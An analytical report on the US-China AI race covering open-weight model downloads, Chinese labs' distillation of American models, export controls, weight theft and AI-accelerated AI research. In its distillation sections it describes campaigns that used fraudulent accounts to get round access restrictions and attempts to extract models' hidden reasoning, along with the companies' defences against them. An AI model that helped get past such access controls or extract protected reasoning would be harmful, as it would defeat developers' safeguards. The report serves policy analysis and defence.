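Chinese developers began by building on American open-weight models. Yi-34B, the best Chinese model at the start of 2024, used Llama's design, but its developer, 01.AI, trained the weights itself. As late as January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of Llama that it had trained to reason like its own R1 model, alongside similar versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

By then Chinese companies had the best open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change to December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model in LM Arena's ratings. The report also tracks downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, and assigns each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

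| Developer's region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in downloads of open-weight models in late July 2025. Qwen alone accounts for 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of new derived models in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026.

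Downloads are a crude measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds one. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads.

Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models on the service rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so these shares leave out less-used models, but they match the trend in downloads.

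The trend seems to have continued. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites a Hugging Face report that counted more than three billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's monthly average over that period was more than three times its February rate. Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of model, since Lambert and Brand excluded some, such as image generators.

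### Why companies that are behind publish their models

The company with the best model can charge for something nobody else sells. A company several months behind gives up much less by publishing its model's weights, and it can gain users and a reputation that it would struggle to buy.

Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, thinks China's openness results from competition between companies, not a government plan. He says Alibaba published Qwen to bring customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted programmers to build on its models. Z.ai earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines.

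The Chinese government has nonetheless encouraged open release. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to the aims of attracting developers, shaping technical standards and depending less on foreign technology. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold to poorer countries. The weights cost a government almost nothing, but it may come to rely on China for the infrastructure around them.

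A shortage of chips is another reason to publish a model's weights, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware and the company can reach users it couldn't serve itself. Moonshot reported in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

If so, American export controls may have encouraged Chinese openness. Jin and colleagues tested this by counting forks, the copies programmers make of each other's code on GitHub, in the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Three were export controls and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. After these events, forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the series the study associates with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference is about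 one extra fork per repository every eight weeks.

This is weak evidence. The study inferred a programmer's country from the hour of the day and assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China. If the hours are in universal time, as is usual for GitHub data, the "Chinese" series includes Europe's working day and the morning on the US east coast. DeepSeek-V3 also came out less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and a popular new model would increase forks regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues call the result an association and note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

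### Chinese companies that close their models

As a company nears the frontier, it has more to lose by publishing its weights. In August 2026, Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model, within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max. It promised to make smaller versions available soon (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

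*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the closed release as a break with earlier flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed. The company has gone back and forth on releasing weights, and Graylin says its managers were debating whether wide use or revenue mattered more. Qwen4-Max is also not clearly better than rivals' open-weight models. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.

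As a compromise, Moonshot was the only provider of Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks after launch. It then published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed.

### American and European releases

American companies have begun to compete again. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculate

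relative adoption = model's downloads / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age.

Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b scored 20, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after two months. Standing out is easier at this size because few companies publish such models, but the scores do show that developers will use a good American model. The scale is still very different. Nvidia, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI together had about 54 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026.

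Meta, once the leader in open-weight models, may be pulling back from releasing its most capable ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Amazon, by contrast, released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

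The French company Mistral is Europe's main developer of open models. In December 2023, 57 per cent of new derived models were based on Mistral's, but by February 2026 the share based on any European model was 4 per cent. Governments still value a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, and national projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on Mistral's models. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported the company's latest large release in late October.

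### How long can a capability stay exclusive?

Once anyone can download a model as good as the leader's, the leader no longer has that capability to itself. Epoch's figures put the lag between closed and open models at four to six months, but that may not be the longest a capability can stay exclusive.

The lag between the best open and closed models is a sound rule of thumb for how far China can trail in access. China can use the best open model, whoever built it, and may be closer to the frontier than that because Chinese companies have their own models before they publish them. If more of them follow Alibaba in keeping models closed, the lag will grow even if China keeps pace, and it will then overstate the American lead. But the lag is an average, and open models trail by longer in some abilities, such as science. It also leaves out any time that the closed model's developer or its government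 had the model before release.

A common reply is that the largest open models are useless without scarce chips. The minimum memory for running one copy is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters. At four bits each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 19 chips. Three standard eight-chip servers would be enough, with some memory left for the text being processed. Those 24 chips are about 3 per cent of the 750 at which the November rule on rented compute begins to apply. An intelligence agency, a university or a well-funded criminal group could obtain that many.

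Chips are a much greater obstacle for anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, for instance to serve a whole economy. So the leader loses sole possession of a capability within months, but it can keep an advantage in using it at scale for as long as it has more compute. Smaller models will weaken this advantage too. Graylin claims that some Qwen models small enough to run on an iPhone perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier, though he cites no test.

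### Should governments restrict releases?

The case for restrictions starts with the fact that a release cannot be undone. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in a 2024 review that rivals could use American open models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. It also saw benefits for cooperation with allies and developing countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the strongest closed models, but it exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of such weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

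Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, open-weight models would slow the leader and shrink its lead. There is little sign of this so far, since spending on AI infrastructure kept growing through more than a year of strong Chinese releases, though it might have grown faster without them.

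In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that American leadership depends on how widely AI spreads through the economy, not on one frontier model. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells the chips that open models run on, as does OpenAI, which sells competing closed models. An article in *Just Security* argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China.

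That argument is strong as long as the best open models are Chinese. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, China would have lost little, because it already had Kimi K3.1 Pro. But publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would give away the whole American lead at once. Foreign governments also have a reason to prefer weights they hold themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that no vendor can withdraw such a model, and three months later Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed that the risk was real.

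Several proposals for open-weight models fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but would hold open models to the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

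The US government has not banned Chinese models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) called it almost certain that the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which bars American firms from dealing with them without a licence. The administration had not done so by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against copying and support for American open models. A ban on American use would protect American companies' sales, but it would not remove the models from computers in other countries.

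Uren also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so such a rule could increase the lag between open and closed models more than anything Washington has proposed, without putting China any further behind.

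## How much of the catch-up comes from copying American models?

Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, saves them time and chips, but nobody has measured how much of their progress it explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites a US official who said the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The published evidence fits the second view better.

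### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as physics problems or programming jobs, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking a result against a known solution. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the good answers one fragment at a time, much as in pretraining. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

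loss = −Σ log *p*(next fragment | prompt and answer so far),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the fragment the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over every fragment of every answer.

In the original method, from 2015, the student also learned the probability the teacher assigned to every other possible fragment. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the ATOM Report on open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't do this with closed models, because the companies don't reveal those probabilities.

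Reuters describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can train on the answer repeatedly.

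Worked reasoning is more useful to a student model than a bare answer because the student can learn the steps. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google followed OpenAI in hiding its models' full reasoning from users. A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### What a student can learn

DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 compared distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47 per cent on an American school mathematics competition. When trained on R1's worked solutions instead, it scored 72.6 per cent, not far below R1's own 79.8. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper and better way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models would still require stronger base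 models and more reinforcement learning.

Copying a model's answers without its reasoning can achieve much less. In an experiment presented at a 2024 machine-learning conference, a 13-billion-parameter model showed essentially no improvement when the copied text used to train it increased from 25 million to 150 million tokens.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In 2025, the OpenThoughts project, which built a public collection of worked solutions, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced better students than the stronger DeepSeek R1. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that open developers have had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models as teachers. Copying from the frontier therefore takes research of its own, which requires skilled people and chips.

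Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, because the model can start by learning from good solutions. Most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. As developers do more reinforcement learning, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes training on a frontier model's outputs as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

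Distillation can be enough for users who need only particular skills. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which covers more than 80 papers and patents.

### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train rival models without permission. The three companies had mostly targeted Claude's ability to program, use software tools and carry out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its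 traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic later made much larger accusations against Alibaba. It first reported 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. By September, it was reporting 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

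Lambert estimates that each exchange in Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 fragments of text. The last column applies that guess to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Fragments of text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
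| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 4 trillion |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model, was trained on about 20 billion fragments of this kind after pretraining. Lambert considers DeepSeek's total negligible but thinks Moonshot's and MiniMax's together could noticeably improve a model. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, they would equal 4 to 11 per cent of the text Meituan used to pretrain LongCat 2.0. These totals may include ordinary work as well as training data, and leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect.

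On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of fragments from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

The advisory is stronger evidence that copying took place than that it was central to the catch-up. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so even a large campaign may supply only a small share of the training data. Some of the dates are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven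 months before GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 was not out by mid-2025 either.

They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and switched it off worldwide for part of the time before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Lambert thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model makes some late copying plausible, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 before Fable 5 was released.

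On 30 September, OpenAI described a separate campaign, which it had first noticed as suspicious activity on 1 July and shut down on 28 July, by which time it suspected 15,000 users. On the two busiest days, 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, far fewer than the roughly one million prompts that Lambert considers typical for this stage of training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the campaign targeted protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI published no evidence for this.

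### The replies

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. An academic response from Fudan University (2026) also calls the technique widely accepted.

They are right about the technique. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some also use Chinese models to train their own. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the American complaint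 is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own architecture and not from copying an existing model. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) lists several of K3's innovations in *国模沉寂两个月*, including a new method of adjusting the parameters during training and a new mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot could hardly have learned these designs from Claude's answers. But a model with an original design can still be trained on Claude's answers, so Moonshot's reply does not refute the accusation of copying.

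Some people in China have acknowledged the practice. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way for them to avoid investing in their own data. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for export controls, so it had reason to pick the most damaging remarks.

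### Two quiet months

If Chinese progress depended heavily on copying, it should have slowed when American companies tightened their defences in the summer of 2026. At first it seemed to slow. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks. But Chinese companies then released no flagship for more than two months, only "Flash" models designed for speed and low cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released strong models in September and October, and many people suspected that Chinese developers could not keep up without copying.

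Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed model. She Zongming called this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models get all their capabilities from distillation.

It is a counterexample to that extreme claim, but we can't tell from the pause or the new model how much copying had helped. The pause may have been a coincidence, since Moonshot kept to its usual schedule, releasing Kimi K2.6 in April, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Developers could also have kept training on answers they had collected before the summer.

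The defences were also still weak when Moonshot was finishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The rate was 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report of 24 November. Therefore, only models trained on data collected since then can properly show how Chinese developers progress without reasoning extracted from American models, and only if other American companies have also prevented such extraction.

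Even perfect defences against distillation would have had little visible effect by October. In the economist Gan's equations, the steady lag is inversely proportional to the rate of diffusion, and distillation accounts for an unknown share of that diffusion. The table shows how a six-month lag would change if all distillation stopped and nothing replaced it.

| Distillation's share of diffusion | Lag after three months | Eventual lag |
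|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 25 per cent | 6.5 months | 8 months |
| 50 per cent | 7.1 months | 12 months |
| 75 per cent | 7.7 months | 24 months |

After three months, the first and last rows differ by a month and a half, which is about the size of the measurement error. The middle column uses Gan's guess that diffusion accounts for 80 per cent of China's progress. With a lower share, the lag would grow even more slowly. The figures in the last column don't depend on that share.

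Anthropic claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. Stopping distillation alone would achieve that only if distillation supplied between half and three-quarters of all diffusion, with the rest coming from published methods, open weights and people who change jobs. Lambert's account of how developers train models makes such a large share unlikely.

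### Familiar tests and new ones

A model trained on another model's answers might do well on tasks like those it was trained on and badly on others. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the related argument that distilled abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Kimi K3 seemed to fit this pattern, since it came close to the best American models on general tests but trailed far behind at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block Claude from answering requests for advanced hacking, so a rival could copy Claude's programming ability but not its most dangerous skills. The two government institutes that tested the models turned off the American safeguards, so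 they measured abilities that a rival could hardly have copied through the public service.

Other Chinese results count against this explanation. Z.ai has also been accused of distilling American models, yet CAISI found its GLM-5.2 about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. If blocked answers were holding back the copiers, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind at hacking than overall. Moonshot then improved very quickly, with Kimi K3.1 Pro solving more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the company's own hacking test. Moonshot credits the new model's gains largely to more reinforcement learning, which suits hacking well because a program can check whether an attack has worked.

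A shortage of compute could cause the same unevenness without any copying. Epoch AI notes that developers with the most compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Developers with fewer chips would then tend to lag most on the newest kinds of task.

Chinese developers may also have focused more on benchmarks. Lambert says they need good scores to win attention, and that this focus makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. If developers work hardest on public tests, their models will do worse on private ones whether or not the training data came from Claude. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train two similar models with the same compute and give only one of them answers from American models. Nobody has published such a comparison at the frontier.

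### Can American companies stop it?

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Anthropic was already developing similar measures in February, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate their defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that copying campaigns are illegal.

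OpenAI's results suggest that a company can protect its models' hidden reasoning quite well. Protecting the answers is much harder because customers pay for them. A company could offer its best model only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling other companies API access to its models. Giving altered answers to customers who look suspicious could also harm those who are honest.

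Chinese developers could also train on the outputs of open-weight models, the best of which are now strong enough to provide good training data and can be used without an account. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models' outputs would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot. Large technology companies have more data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos. Limits on chips and on distillation would partly reinforce each other, because a developer needs compute to train on what it has copied.

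### Stealing secrets and weights

A spy can steal chip designs, training methods or model weights, which a developer cannot get by collecting a model's answers. In the best-known case, the Justice Department indicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and, according to Axios, sharing them with two Chinese companies. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine.

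Such designs would help China where it is weakest, but they don't include the machines or the practical experience needed to make the chips. Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights could use them immediately. Neither the three agencies' advisory nor the company statements above allege that a Chinese developer has taken an American model's weights. OpenAI said that the people behind July's campaign had not broken into its databases.

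Companies may not be able to prevent such a theft. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that if a state made stealing his company's weights its top priority, "they would succeed" (Schneider and Mittelsteadt, *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*). Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded the following year that laboratories could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. Companies have since improved their security, but attackers can now also use AI to find software flaws.

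Stealing the best American model would close the whole gap overnight, but the gap would then reopen. In Gan's simplest model, about five months after stealing the leader's best model, a follower would again be half as far behind as it was before the theft, unless the stolen model also sped up its research. Soviet spies similarly saved time on one weapon, the atomic bomb. To stay level, China would have to steal each new model soon after an American company finished it. China could also keep a stolen model secret and use it only for intelligence or military work, in which case public measurements would still show China several months behind.

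## Could AI that does AI research make the lead permanent?

AI is already speeding up AI research inside American companies, but it has probably less than doubled the overall pace. That is too little to put the lead beyond China's reach. If the speedup becomes much larger, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability.

The argument for a permanent lead is that a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. American companies have the strongest models first and more chips to run them on, so AI should speed up their research more than China's. Each better model they build would then speed up their research further, widening the gap. In its essay *2028*, Anthropic describes a compute advantage that "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Developers need chips both to run AI researchers and to test the ideas those researchers produce.

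This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement. Some people use the term whenever models help to improve models, which already happens, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two economists suggest asking instead how strong the feedback is.

### A fixed lag and a growing gap

When progress accelerates, the leader can pull far ahead in ability while the lag in months stays the same. The fuller version of the economist Gan's model covers such a period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering (0 on the scale below) to when it surpasses human scientists in every field (100). Gan assumes that better models make research ten times as productive over this range, that compute doubles every six months, and that the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 100.

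The table, calculated from Gan's equations, follows the leader and three possible followers, all of which start six months behind.

| Month | Leader | Follower that stays exactly six months behind | Follower in Gan's calibration | Same follower with no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 12 | 29 | 10 | 11 | −3 |
| 18 | 100 | 29 | 36 | −1 |

The first follower's gap with the leader grows from 6 points to 71, though its lag never changes. The leader's models make research 14 per cent more productive than the follower's models do at the start, and five times as productive by the end.

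The follower in Gan's calibration closes about a tenth of the gap each month through diffusion. It gains more each month as the gap widens, so its lag shrinks to about five months, even though it ends up 64 points behind. Without diffusion, the same follower barely improves and its lag grows to 19 months. In this model, faster research lengthens the lag only if diffusion fails. A follower with half the leader's compute would stay six months behind even without diffusion.

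The most doubtful of these assumptions is probably that a follower can keep absorbing a tenth of the gap however wide it gets, since new methods may need models or chips the follower doesn't have.

Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead in raw ability at four to eight months. A follower four months behind on the leader's path in the table would be at 41 when the leader reached 100, and a follower eight months behind would be at 21. The project's forecasters have median dates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. They also warn that theft could give China superhuman AI right after the United States has it.

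### How much faster is research now?

The best way to measure the effect would be to give some researchers AI, withhold it from others and compare their output. METR ran such an experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Models have improved a great deal since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable and said programmers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier.

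The most detailed figures are Anthropic's own. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both the eightfold and the fourfold figures overstate the real gain.

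Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's whole output. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and AI multiplies their code by *M* without helping with anything else, the simplest economic model gives

researcher speed-up = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, researchers become 2.8 times as productive. This figure hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because the extra code may be wordier or less useful than what people wrote before.

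Research also needs compute, which AI assistants don't supply. Kwa cites a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If compute stays fixed, making researchers 2.5 times as fast makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress.

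Models help most when people set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to make a small training program run faster. The best model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap defined in the problem, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

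Models' judgement about what to try next is improving more slowly. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Another model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

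If AI were speeding up research dramatically, models should be improving faster. The evidence that they are is mixed. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete now doubles every four months instead of every seven. On Epoch AI's index, however, the best American score rose by 7.4 points in the first half of 2026, about the same as the 7.6-point rise in the previous six months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, likewise finds good evidence of progress towards automated research but is less sure how it will affect the pace of AI development.

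The effect on the lead depends on how much more the newest models help than models six months older. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, two quarters before it reached eight times. Putting both figures through the two formulas gives research speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.8. A company with the newest models would therefore do research a little over a third faster than an otherwise identical company with models six months older.

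### When would a lead compound?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would keep growing until the follower could no longer catch up. AGI here means AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma's summary, which has the same title, explains that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors eroded as the technology spread, rivals copied it and returns diminished. An AI lead would last only if its benefits built up faster than these forces eroded them.

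Gan's simplest equation can include this condition. Suppose that for each point of the gap, the leader gains an extra *r* points a month and diffusion takes back *δ*. If *r* is smaller than *δ*, the gap still settles, but at a higher level, which is twice as high if *r* is half of *δ*. If *r* is larger, the gap grows without limit. In the earlier example, a leader gaining two points a month was 12 points and six months ahead. An advantage of a little over a third from better models would give that leader about half a point a month, while diffusion takes back 1.6. On these rough numbers, the feedback would have to be about three times as strong for the lead to grow without limit.

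Sytsma's model is broader because it follows two economies, not just two AI programmes. It compares their incomes per person:

income ratio = (capital ratio)^*α* × (technology ratio × deployment ratio)^(1−*α*),

where technology is how good each side's AI is, deployment is how much useful labour AI adds, and *α* is capital's share of output. There are three ways for a lead to feed on itself. Better AI can speed up AI research, wide use can produce data that improves the models, or income from AI can pay for data centres that the follower can't afford. The last could work even if the follower had equally good models.

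Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower with the gap still growing. That threshold is extreme. If *α* is a third and both sides have the same capital per person, the leader needs a 1,000-fold combined advantage in technology and deployment to reach it. Even so, between 40 and 60 per cent of the simulations did, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. The median time was about ten years when AI research drove the process, and the fastest cases took three years.

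These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the odds of American dominance. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. In 96 per cent of the runaway cases, AI sped up its own development. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations became runaway cases without this feedback, nearly all through investment in data centres. A permanent lead is therefore unlikely in this model unless the feedback becomes strong.

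### Unreleased models

What speeds up a company's research is the best model its own staff can use, which may be better than anything on sale. The lag between the two countries' internal models is

internal lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release.

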